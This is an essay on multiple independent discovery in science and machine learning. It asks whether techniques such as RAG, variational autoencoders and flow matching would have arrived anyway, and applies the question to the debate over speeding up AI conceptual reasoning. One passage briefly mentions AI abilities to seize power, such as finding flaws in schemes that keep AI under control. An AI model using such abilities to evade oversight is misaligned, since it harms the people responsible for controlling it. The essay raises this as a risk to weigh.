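# Multiple independent discovery in machine learning, and whether techniques arrive regardless of who publishes them

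## The argument from repeated discovery

Multiple independent discovery occurs when two or more people or groups find the same thing while working separately. The usual example is Newton and Leibniz with calculus. Machine learning has many candidates, including two systems released in 2020 that looked up Wikipedia passages to help answer questions. Kelvin Guu and colleagues at Google released the first, REALM, in February. In May, Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them at Facebook, released a system that wrote its answers from the passages it found, and their name for the method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), stuck.

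Some people conclude from pairs like this that neither Google nor Facebook made much difference by building the method or making it public. They reason that because both companies developed it within four months, it would presumably have arrived whatever either one did. People make the same argument about language models that work through a problem step by step, browse the web or call a calculator. The argument has five steps, and each has to be tested separately.

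1. Several groups found the technique at about the same time. Dated papers can confirm or refute this, once someone has settled how alike two results must be to count as one technique.
2. They found it independently. Here the question is who had read whose work, and who had talked to whom.
3. So it would have arrived without any one of them. That depends on how often discoveries happen more than once, and on whether a repeat is good evidence that a technique was inevitable.
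4. It would have arrived soon. Testing this takes an estimate, in months or years, of how long everyone else would have needed.
5. So one group's developing or publishing it changes little. Even if the wait would have been short, there remains the question of what publication does to everyone else's work in the meantime.

The argument from "two groups found it" to "publishing it made no difference" takes several separate steps, which are easy to overlook. A person can accept any one of them and reject the next.

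The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery a *multiple* if two or more people or groups make it independently, and a *singleton* if only one does. *Ripeness* means that everything a discovery needs is already available to many people. *Counterfactual delay* is how much later a technique would have arrived without a given contributor.

In its strongest form, the argument relies only on publication dates. If Guu and colleagues had never developed REALM, and Lewis and colleagues had still released the same system on the same day, the method would have been delayed by at most the gap between the two papers, a little over three months. That bound is tight, but it depends entirely on the assumption that Lewis and colleagues would have done the same work without REALM. They cited REALM and presented their system as an extension of that line of work to models that write free text, so the pair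 is a much better example of near-simultaneity than of independence. The bound also covers the loss of only one group. Both systems used BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and the gap between the two papers can't be used to estimate how long the field would have waited without BERT.

### Language models, and three ways to change what they do

A language model is a program that predicts text. In *pretraining*, the first long stage of training, developers show it an enormous amount of writing and adjust its parameters (internal numbers, often billions of them) so that at each point it gives a high probability to the word or word fragment that came next. To write, the model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats. Most of the techniques in dispute are ways of getting better results from a model after pretraining.

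*Prompting* changes the text that the model receives, but not the model itself. For example, if a user adds "let's think step by step" to a question, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, many models will write out intermediate steps before the answer, and their answers to hard problems are then more often right. *Fine-tuning* changes the model's parameters by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Human judges, another model, or an automatic check can score the attempts, as when a program compares a numerical answer with the known solution. Epoch AI's *the promise of reasoning models* describes reasoning models as language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve complex problems. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1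 are early examples.

These methods require very different resources to try, which matters for ripeness. Anyone with access to a model can find a useful prompt by chance in an afternoon. Large-scale reinforcement learning takes engineers, a strong starting model and a lot of computing power, so many fewer groups can find out what it does. The "others" who would have found a method might be thousands of hobbyists in the first case and a handful of companies in the second.

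Machine learning researchers usually post a *preprint*, a paper that has not yet gone through peer review, on a public server instead of waiting for a journal. The server records the date of every version. A group must have had its result by the date of the first version, but the work may have taken two weeks or a year, and a company may have delayed publishing it. Conference deadlines also bunch papers together, so two groups can post in the same week because they were aiming at the same conference. Authors also revise their preprints, so a citation of a rival in the current version may be missing from the first. If two preprints appear six weeks apart and each rests on months of experiments, it's fair to conclude that neither group built its project on the other's paper. Ideas could still have passed between them through a conference talk, a shared former colleague or a rumour.

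### The dispute over AI tools for reasoning

The argument would be a historical curiosity if nobody acted on it. Among the people with a use for it are those who want to make AI better at reasoning and research because they think this will make the arrival of advanced AI go better. Part of this work goes by the name "AI for epistemics", which Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains as getting AI systems to give answers that lead people towards the truth, and building tools that help users reason well. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of assistants that could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of a fast-moving situation. (Forethought is a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI.)

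A more technical project comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, working with the AI company Anthropic. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) aim to measure how well models handle questions that experiments and proofs can't settle in practice, so that people have to rely on argument. In their main test, models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on subjects like philosophy and the risks of AI, and the ratings are compared with those of human experts. Two smaller tests check whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent and whether it can reason about decision theory. They want to measure these abilities because, they write, whether people deal with AI risks in time depends heavily on how early AI can do this kind of work relative to when it acquires dangerous abilities.

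The objection is that better reasoning can be used for any purpose, regardless of who wanted it or why. The essay *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises this objection and expresses nervousness about all projects that try to speed up the capabilities alignment research needs. (*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.) Today's models are bad at alignment research partly because they handle messy conceptual questions badly and are unreliable where there is no correct answer to check against. But the same weaknesses hold them back at AI research in general. Fixing them would probably speed up AI as a whole, leaving less time for work that depends on calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique, or developing ways to verify who is using how much computing power. The essay's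 favourite example is the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get a bit more reflection from a model but, according to the essay, led to reasoning models.

In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) take seriously the same worry from the perspective of people building AI tools. Some tools, such as software that helps people negotiate, are so far removed from core AI development that any effect on its pace is likely to be very small, but automating research in one field may spill over into others. In those cases, they would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been if AI in general had come later.

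In a long comment on *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a researcher who builds datasets of this kind replies that the methods are coming anyway. The commenter's example is "reinforcement pretraining", roughly the use of reinforcement learning in the stage where models ordinarily just learn to predict text. If something like that works, the commenter expects other researchers, or some future version of Anthropic's model Claude, to figure it out, because it would be useful for so many things. The commenter also argues that AI companies already push so hard on general abilities that an outsider can hardly add to them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly say that when people try to hold back a technology with large financial prizes, discouraging some developers may just leave a gap for others to fill. Before this dispute, *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying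 to solve*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, had already attacked the researcher Paul Christiano's use of the reply.

Neither version of the reply mentions a past case of double discovery. Both argue from incentives that someone will find the technique, because many capable people have reason to look for it. This is a shortcut to steps 3 and 4 of the argument, and the record of multiples is evidence on whether the shortcut is reliable. The reply looks good if techniques that many people had reason to want were discovered several times within months, and much worse if nobody picked some of them up for years.

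Even if every step held, the reply would show only that the harm is small. As one commenter on the Conjecture post points out, nobody could reasonably use it to recommend pure capabilities work. It is actually a reason against such work, because if others would have found a general technique next month anyway, finding it this month does little harm but also little good. The commenter who builds datasets accepts this, and gives redundancy as the stronger reason for leaving general training techniques alone.

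So the builders look for skills that the companies neglect. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a project description from a research training programme, acknowledges that many of the relevant skills are ones that cause AI risk and that companies train by default. It targets the skills that default training will barely improve, or may even make worse, for instance by teaching models to flatter. The dataset builder draws an analogy with Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of them could make language models much better at Ainu without making them any better at debating ethics in English. Similarly, someone could record philosophers' discussions as training data, or do the tedious work of writing grading instructions for philosophical answers, without much improving AI in other areas.

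The two sides disagree mainly about whether philosophy is enough like Ainu. The essay's author finds it hard to believe that this research is tractable and overlaps with general capabilities if no easy gains remain in general capabilities. The dataset builder sees no conflict, since a partial overlap leaves room for skills that don't carry over. The dataset builder also reports hearing from capabilities researchers that training on one kind of task typically doesn't generalise very far at smaller scales, and that prompts that draw out longer reasoning are something of an exception. This report is second-hand, and the dataset builder disclaims expertise on the point, but it bears on how much can be inferred from one famous example.

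A builder who moves to neglected skills, however, can no longer say that a discovery was coming anyway, because nobody else was about to make it. Whatever follows, good or bad, is much more the builder's own doing. The dataset builder recognizes this, and worries most about abilities that would help an AI seize power but that no company is trying to train, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to keep AI systems under control. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) raises a related objection: weakness at this sort of reasoning is a large part of what makes current AIs safe, so fixing it early could lead sooner to AIs that pursue bad aims coherently. Repeated discovery is little help against that objection, because the more plausible it is that ordinary development would have fixed the weakness just as soon, the less reason there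 was to work on it.

It also matters how soon a technique would have arrived anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt defend tool-building against the charge of futility by noting that a market may take a year or two to catch up with a deliberate push, and that even a short-lived lead can be vital at a crucial moment. That is reasonable, but an unwanted lead in general AI capability could come at a crucial moment too. Cooper and colleagues report that results on their index have climbed roughly linearly since late 2024. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and they loosely expected their main test to start to saturate within about a year. If that's right, ordinary progress is already delivering much of what the index measures, and a special effort gains perhaps some months. The builders evidently think months are worth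 having. They can still hold that their work speeds up AI in general by only days, since the two effects needn't be equal, but then their case depends on an estimate of that speedup.

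## When two results count as the same discovery, made independently

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, the planet Neptune (Adams and Leverrier), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They took their cases from histories of science and put question marks next to doubtful names. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino and Harvey had contributed such different things.

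Many of the entries pair results that came decades or centuries apart, so they don't show whether a technique would have arrived within months. Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, and Laplace proposed it again in 1796. Mendel reported his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered some of them in 1900. For the principle of hydrostatics, the list pairs Simon Stevin, in 1608, with Archimedes, who died about 1,800 years earlier.

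### Merton's claim that multiples are the rule

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that people had been rediscovering the idea of multiples for centuries without doing much with it beyond making lists. In a 1961 paper, he had hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that the singletons need explaining rather than the multiples.

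Merton explained singletons as forestalled multiples. One person publishes, and the others who were working towards the same result read about it and stop. John Hedley Brooke gives the popular version, that if Darwin hadn't got there first, someone else would have, and Wallace almost did.

Part of Merton's evidence was that unpublished discoveries get made again. Many of Henry Cavendish's results were still unknown after his death, and other people later found the same things. Scientists' behavior is further evidence. Merton found them hiding early work, publishing too soon and fighting over who was first. They would have had no reason to hurry if they thought nobody else could make their discoveries. In one survey of eminent American scientists, rivalry ranked second only to curiosity as a motive for work.

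Merton had a rule of thumb that when a biographer says a scientist cared little about priority, a priority fight will probably appear soon after in the book. A biographer of the surgeon William Halsted called him indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages later includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1968) identified the race for priority as the main story in James Watson's account of finding the structure of DNA, in which Watson keeps a close eye on the rival he had to beat.

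This is decent evidence that scientists *believe* others are close behind, though they may be wrong. They also race mostly for results that are widely known to be worth having, such as the structure of DNA, whose value several laboratories recognized. The fear of being beaten is much weaker evidence about discoveries that nobody else had thought of looking for.

Forestalled multiples also make Merton's hypothesis hard to refute. If two people make the same discovery, that supports the hypothesis, and if only one person makes it, a defender can reply that publication stopped the others. The hypothesis therefore accounts for singletons far too easily, which is a stronger objection than the complaint from critics in *Multiple Discovery* (2026) that it doesn't account for them.

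The hypothesis becomes testable if its defenders have to produce the missing rival's draft or notebook, or a project the rival dropped on reading the news. Another test is to look at results that hardly anyone read, since those can't have stopped many people. The outcome of this second test depends on whether the theory sets a time limit. Few people noticed when Mendel published his laws, and it took 35 years for others to find them again. That delay fits the claim that somebody would eventually find them, but counts against the claim that somebody was about to. Merton wrote that inevitability holds only under conditions that are still poorly identified, because historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed.

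### Did the discoverers of energy conservation find one thing?

Ogburn and Thomas listed the conservation of energy, the law that energy can change form but its total stays the same, on a single line. In 1959 the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made it the standard example of simultaneous discovery. He counted twelve people who had grasped essential parts of the idea, most of them in the 1830s and 1840s.

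Kuhn called the twelve "pioneers" because he knew they hadn't all found the same thing. *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) describes how he divided them. Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann Helmholtz each had a general law and applied it to measured quantities. Four others had only the conversion rate between heat and mechanical work. The remaining four, including Michael Faraday, thought that the forces of nature turn into one another but had no quantity that stayed constant. Kuhn thought the discoveries clustered because conditions at the time favored them, namely a growing number of known conversions (electricity into magnetism, for example), an interest in engines, and a German philosophical belief in one indestructible force.

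Yehuda Elkana, another historian, denied in 1970 that the discovery of energy conservation was simultaneous. On his account, as Katzir summarises it, a group of English researchers wanted to know how efficiently one mechanical power could produce another, and ended up showing that heat is a kind of motion. A mostly German group asked where animals get their heat and whether anything in nature is conserved, and Helmholtz turned those questions into a mathematical law. So the two groups had different problems and got different answers. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, raise the same difficulty, since a discovery is simultaneous only if everyone discovered the same thing, and these people described their findings quite differently. Even the word "energy" came into use late. Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, writes that Mayer's and Joule's discoveries look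 like one only in hindsight.

Colding's case shows that two results can be independent without being the same. He was a Danish engineer who began with the religious conviction that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and so could not perish. His teacher, the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, told him to get some data. In 1843 Colding reported that the heat from friction was strictly proportional to the work spent. Kragh says he knew nothing of Mayer's or Joule's work at the time. Others were also unlikely to have learned of the result from him, since his paper stayed unpublished until 1856 and then came out in Danish. This much is a strong example of multiple discovery. But Colding also believed that thinking consumed natural forces, so that heat, electricity and the others must continuously decline as intellectual life advanced. In his full law, only the sum of natural *and* mental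 forces stayed constant, which is not the conservation of energy.

Most of the other pioneers were less isolated. *Kuhn Revisited*, a talk given in Edinburgh in July 2026, extends the twelve to twenty and concludes that virtually all of them either had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought. Mayer and Helmholtz were also both reacting to the chemist Justus Liebig's muddled account of a "vital force" that did work in living things. Katzir also finds that, from the late 1810s, researchers such as Fresnel, Ampère and Carnot were already getting new results from the assumption that nobody can make power out of nothing. All this is compatible with ripeness, and may even support Kuhn's case that the idea was close to the surface, but it weakens the case for counting twelve separate discoveries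 and treating each as independent evidence.

The same trouble arises with physical substances as with abstract laws. The 1922 list credits Scheele and Priestley with discovering oxygen, both in 1774. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn asks whether Priestley or Lavoisier, if either, discovered it first. In 1775 Lavoisier still thought the gas was pure ordinary air. By 1777 he had decided that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted. Whether Priestley discovered oxygen depends on whether it is enough to have collected the gas without understanding what it was.

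### Broad labels and central messages

The economist Jacob Schmookler, in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), thought that many of Ogburn and Thomas's multiples looked like the same invention only because their labels were so broad. "Steamboat" and "flying machine" name whole classes of machine, and two people who each built one may have invented different things. The historian Edward Constant made a similar point about steam turbines in *On the Diversity and Co-Evolution of Technological Multiples* (1978). Gustaf de Laval drove a single wheel at very high speed and used his turbines for cream separators. Charles Parsons let the steam expand through many stages and used his to generate electricity. They made the same discovery if the discovery is "the steam turbine", but their designs were not equally suited to a power station.

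Another economist, Don Patinkin, proposed a stricter test in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983). He asked whether Michał Kalecki or a group of Swedish economists had anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*. One can usually find a sentence in earlier work that looks like a later discovery, but Patinkin would credit the earlier writer only if the idea was the work's central message, one its author stressed and built on. He found that neither Kalecki nor the Swedes met this test.

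Patinkin's test guards well against hindsight, but it may be too strict for estimating a delay, because someone else can still pick up a result that its author mentions only in passing. But if even the author didn't notice that the result was important, there's little reason to think readers would have.

Defenders of multiple discovery reasonably reply that people who worked apart will have different starting points, examples and vocabulary. A historian who insists on identical formulations will therefore throw out the most independent cases and keep the ones where somebody copied. They can add that a missing discoverer makes little difference if someone else's result could have been used in place of the missing one, even if the two weren't identical.

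Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, turn this idea of functional equivalence into a measurement. They search more than 40 million journal articles and count papers as a multiple when they independently displace the same reference, meaning roughly that later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the older work behind it. This avoids much of the argument over individual cases, but it is closer to testing whether two papers serve the same purpose than whether they use the same mechanism, since two different methods can make the same old one obsolete. Citations also don't show whether the authors had talked to each other.

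### Four checks for a claimed pair

These disputes suggest four things to ask about any two results that look like one discovery.

1. **Same mechanism.** Would an expert who understood one of them recognise the other as the same procedure under a different name?
2. **Same purpose.** Did both groups want it for the same job, and did both see that it did that job?
3. **No knowledge of the other.** Had either group read or heard about the other's work before settling on its own?
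4. **No shared tip-off.** Did one recent hint set both groups going?

People tend to forget that two discoverers may have had the same tip-off. Francis Galton, in *English Men of Science*, described vague ideas that circulate in conversation and literature until someone quicker than the rest sees their significance. Darwin and Wallace, as Brooke notes, each remembered Malthus at a critical moment. It can be hard to separate a tip-off from ordinary background knowledge, and the best guide is probably how recent and how specific it was. Everyone in 1840 knew that rubbing two things together warms them, but that knowledge was too old and too general to count as a tip-off. If a particular paper came out in the spring and two groups extended it in the autumn, their results are only partly independent, because part of the discovery was already in that paper.

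Two results prompted by the same hint can still be useful evidence. If thousands of people had seen the hint, the fact that two groups acted on it within weeks suggests that others could have done so too. But the pair doesn't show that the hint itself would have come from somewhere else. To argue that from repeated discovery, we would need evidence that the hint was also discovered independently.

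### Five cases from machine learning

Variational autoencoders come close to passing all four checks. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input, such as an image, into a few numbers, with some randomness, and learns to rebuild the input from them. Training requires calculating how the result would change if each parameter moved slightly, and a random draw interferes with that calculation. The solution is to draw standard noise *ε* separately and then compute the numbers as *z* = *μ* + *σε*. The network supplies *μ* and *σ*, and the noise is just another input, so the calculation becomes possible.

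Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted this method on 20 December 2013 in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* on 16 January 2014. Both groups wanted a way to train models that generate data, and both added a second network that estimates the hidden numbers from the image. A later version of Kingma and Welling's paper describes the DeepMind work as developed independently. The 27 days between the two papers, which included Christmas, would have been very little time to read the first paper, build the models and write the second.

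Even here, the number of discoverers depends on how the discovery is defined. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla also published the noise trick in 2014, but without the second network. Three groups therefore published the trick, and two of them combined it with the second network to make what people now call a variational autoencoder.

The noise trick works for quantities that vary smoothly but fails for a choice between options, such as picking one word out of a thousand. On 2 November 2016, Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh posted a way round this in *The Concrete Distribution*. On 3 November, Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole posted *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The two distributions are the same one. If the options have probabilities *π*₁, *π*₂ and so on, the method adds a random number *g*ᵢ of a particular kind (Gumbel noise) to each log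 *π*ᵢ, divides by a "temperature" *τ*, and converts the results into proportions that sum to one:

*y*ᵢ = exp((log *π*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp((log *π*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/*τ*)

At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one option, so the result is close to a discrete choice but still varies smoothly enough for training.

The two results match very closely in mechanism and purpose, and Jang and colleagues write that the other group discovered the distribution independently. The one-day gap is less remarkable because submissions to the ICLR conference closed on 4 November. Both groups could have reached the result without a tip-off, since they were extending the 2013–14 trick to the obvious case it didn't cover. But some authors on each side worked for Google Brain or DeepMind, which had the same parent company, so ideas could have passed between the groups.

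Image captioning is a much messier case. In November 2014 the *New York Times* reported that teams at Google and Stanford, working independently, had built software that could describe photographs in sentences. Junhua Mao and colleagues, at Baidu and UCLA, had already posted a captioning system on 4 October, and a Toronto group followed on 10 November. Papers from Google and Berkeley came out on 17 November, one from Microsoft on 18 November, and the Stanford paper on 7 December. Many of these groups were aiming to submit to the CVPR computer vision conference, whose deadline was in mid-November.

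All of them wanted a program that turns a picture into a sentence, but they didn't all use the same mechanism. Google's *Show and Tell*, by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, passed a summary of the whole image to a network that wrote the caption word by word. The Stanford system first learned which parts of a picture go with which phrases. Microsoft's system detected likely words, used a more traditional language model to assemble them into sentences, and then ranked the candidates. *Show and Tell* also cites Mao and colleagues and calls their approach very similar to its own, with some important differences. Vinyals and colleagues therefore knew of that work by the time they wrote up their own, but this doesn't show that they got the idea from it.

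They had a more obvious source in a translation system that Vinyals and two Google colleagues had published in September 2014, in which one network read a sentence and another wrote it out in a second language. *Show and Tell* presents its model as the same design with the sentence-reading network replaced by one that processes an image. Other groups had access to the same translation work, good image-recognition networks and a large new collection of captioned photographs, so captioning was about as ready to be discovered as a technique can be. The burst of captioning papers is not evidence of how long the field would otherwise have waited for the translation systems.

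In 2022 three groups arrived at what most people now call flow matching, a way of training a model to turn random noise into images or other data. Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu posted their "rectified flow" paper on 7 September. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden posted theirs, on "stochastic interpolants", on 30 September, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues followed with *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* on 6 October. In the simplest version, training takes a noise sample *x*₀ and a data sample *x*₁, picks a point on the straight line between them, *x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tx*₁, and teaches the network to predict the direction from *x*₀ to *x*₁, which is *x*₁ − *x*₀. To generate new data, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

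The three papers share this core but add different things to it. Liu and colleagues wanted to make the paths straight, so that a few steps would be enough, and to convert one kind of data into another. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden allowed many kinds of path between the two samples. Lipman and colleagues showed that the method covered the popular diffusion models (which learn to remove noise from data gradually) as a special case, and they describe the other two papers as concurrent work. Patinkin might have doubted that the three papers share one central message, but any of them would have been enough for someone who only wanted to train an image generator. All three groups also had the same clue from diffusion models, since researchers had shown in 2020 that a diffusion model can generate data by following a smooth path of this kind.

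The last pair comes from two Chinese companies in February 2025. When a language model reads a long text, its attention mechanism compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention*, dated 16 February, and Moonshot AI's *MoBA*, dated 18 February, both divide the text into blocks and train the model to look closely only at the blocks that seem relevant. *Native Sparse Attention* also adds a compressed view of the whole text and a window on the most recent words. *MoBA* has neither, but a model can switch between it and ordinary full attention.

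So the two methods have the same purpose and share a main idea. Two days is too short for either company to have taken the method from the other's paper, and Moonshot reported that its Kimi assistant was already using MoBA for long requests. A tip-off is harder to rule out. Other researchers had published ways of selecting blocks of text in 2024, mostly for models that had already finished training. Both companies also knew about "mixture of experts" models, in which a small component chooses which parts of the network to use for each word, and Moonshot named its method, Mixture of Block Attention, after these models.

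### What conferences count as concurrent

Machine learning conferences have rules for such cases, because a reviewer may want to reject a paper for resembling one its authors had no chance to read. NeurIPS's 2024 rules treated papers that appeared online within two months of a submission as contemporaneous, and told reviewers not to reject the submission because of how it compared with them. The Association for Computational Linguistics sets the window at three months before the deadline. ICLR's 2025 guide allowed four months, counted from publication at a peer-reviewed venue, and said authors may be excused for not knowing about work available only as a preprint.

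These rules are meant to treat authors fairly, and they don't establish whether two results were independent. A group can copy an idea from a preprint in the first week of the window and still qualify, while a group that worked in isolation for a year can fall outside the window because it was slow to write up. RAG appeared too long after REALM to fit a two-month window, but ICLR's guide would have excused RAG for overlooking the REALM preprint, which RAG in fact cites.

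## How often discoveries are made more than once

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up once, at random. Some apples will be grabbed by more than one person. Price used this to calculate how many double discoveries luck alone would produce.

Any one picker misses a given apple with probability 999/1,000, so all of them miss it with probability (999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. That leaves roughly 368 apples untouched. The other numbers come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an unlikely thing happens when it has many chances to happen. If an apple attracts *λ* hands on average, the probability that exactly *k* hands reach it is

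P(*k*) = *λ*ᵏ e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

When there are as many pickers as apples, *λ* is 1, and two or more people reach for about 264 of the apples. By coincidence, Merton's 1961 collection also contained 264 multiples, so the two sets of numbers are easy to compare.

| Hands on the apple, or discoverers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price's model, 1,000 apples | 368 | 368 | 184 | 61 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
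| Merton's multiples | unknown | unknown | 179 | 51 | 17 | 6 | 11 |

Merton's row starts at two because a list of multiples leaves out singletons, and nobody can list the discoveries that no one has made.

In the model, 368 of the 632 apples that anyone reaches for attract only one picker, even though no one warns the others away. Singletons therefore don't need a special explanation, and Merton's idea that they are forestalled multiples is only one possible explanation. The model also leaves more than a third of all the apples unpicked. A field can produce hundreds of multiples and still miss hundreds of discoveries that were within reach.

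If discoveries were close to inevitable, few would be singletons, meaning discoveries made only once. If researchers arrived at possible discoveries at random, each would have to be made about three times on average for 95% of them to be found, and then only 16% of those found would be singletons.

Duplication also looks more common to the pickers than to someone counting apples, because 368 people have an apple to themselves while the other 632 are competing for 264 apples. Scientists who feel that they have many rivals may be describing their own experience accurately, even if most discoveries are made only once.

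### Fitting the model to the historical lists

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, summarises a series of papers that tested Price's model. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had, both on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. A year later he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: chance, genius, and the zeitgeist, the idea that the times had made the discovery ready. Chance was the best explanation, followed by the zeitgeist.

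The number of singletons can be estimated even from a list that omits them, because the formula fixes the ratio between each count and the next. The ratio of triplets to doublets should be *λ*/3. Merton had 51 triplets and 179 doublets, so *λ* is about 0.85, which gives the expected numbers of singletons and of "nulltons", the potential discoveries that nobody makes. Simonton estimates that multiples are less common than singletons and that nulltons make up more than a third of potential discoveries.

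The nullton figure is much less reliable than the fit. In 1986 Simonton ran six simulations that started from the same chance mechanism and added complications, such as news of other people's successes and failures, or discoveries that differ in difficulty. All six produced the same pattern of doublets, triplets and so on, but different numbers of nulltons. So even a very good fit to the observed multiples doesn't settle how many discoveries nobody would have made, and a claim of inevitability depends on that number.

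The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that Price's pickers know nothing about each other, whereas scientists communicate. They preferred a "contagious" Poisson model, in which one discovery changes the odds of another. They thought it lowers those odds because news of a discovery discourages other scientists. Simonton replied that the mean and variance of the historical counts are nearly equal, as the simple Poisson model requires. He found little contagion, and it made another discovery slightly more likely, not less.

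This reply is weaker than it looks, because some discoveries may be easier to make than others. More people would make the easier ones, and in the counts this looks just like positive contagion. Differences in ease would raise the estimate while forestalling lowered it, so a value near zero could mean that neither effect exists or that they roughly cancel. The model needs some forestalling anyway, because its simple form has no dates and can't explain why multiples cluster in time. Simonton himself used a contagious version, with a restriction for communication, to account for this clustering.

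The right-hand end of the table shows some sign that some discoveries were easier to make than others. Merton lists 11 discoveries with six or more discoverers, while the model predicts about one. The ratio of quadruplets to triplets implies a *λ* of 1.3, and the ratio of quintuplets to quadruplets implies 1.8, though a true Poisson distribution would give the same *λ* for both. The model still fits well overall because 230 of the 264 multiples are doublets or triplets. Part of the excess could come from how discoveries were recorded, since historians are more likely to notice a discovery with six claimants than one with two. Simonton suspected that the lists miss many multiples, especially those with few discoverers.

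### Counting every discovery in a field

Brian Potter points out in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, excerpted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), that the number of known examples suggests multiple invention can't be very rare but doesn't give its rate. Measuring the rate requires taking a whole field, or a fair sample of it, and checking how many of the discoveries were made independently more than once. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together the main attempts to do this.

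In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 16% said more than once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy doubles this to about 2.5% per project, assuming that people were halfway through on average. This may be too low, because at 2.5% a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of being beaten at least once. But the 63% figure may itself be too high if people remember a rival's partly similar result as the same one.

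Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and before publishing they deposit each finished shape in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The deposit usually stays confidential until the paper comes out, so two teams can finish the same work without seeing each other's result, and the archive will record both. Hill and Stein found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017, counting closely related proteins as the same. This method catches finished projects that a search of journals might miss, but not those that teams gave up on halfway.

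Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for repeated ideas in evolutionary medicine by tracking vocabulary. They collected the technical words in papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in a later year. They found 3,488, of which 197 (5.6%) entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy guesses that the real figure is nearer 2–3%. A new word usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field, so these repeats are rather modest discoveries.

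When later authors keep citing two papers together in the same brackets, they are probably crediting both with the same finding. Michaël Bikard used this pattern to find 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The paired papers tend to have similar texts and dates, and journals often printed them back to back, though Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs are more alike than others.

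Dividing the number of pairs by the total number of papers gives about 0.04%, but this is misleading. Clancy explains that a pair can qualify only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Nobody has said how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met these conditions. If one in fifty could, the rate would be a little under 2%.

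Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the period that probably produced the disputes, and gets 0.02%, about a hundredth of the rate in some academic fields.

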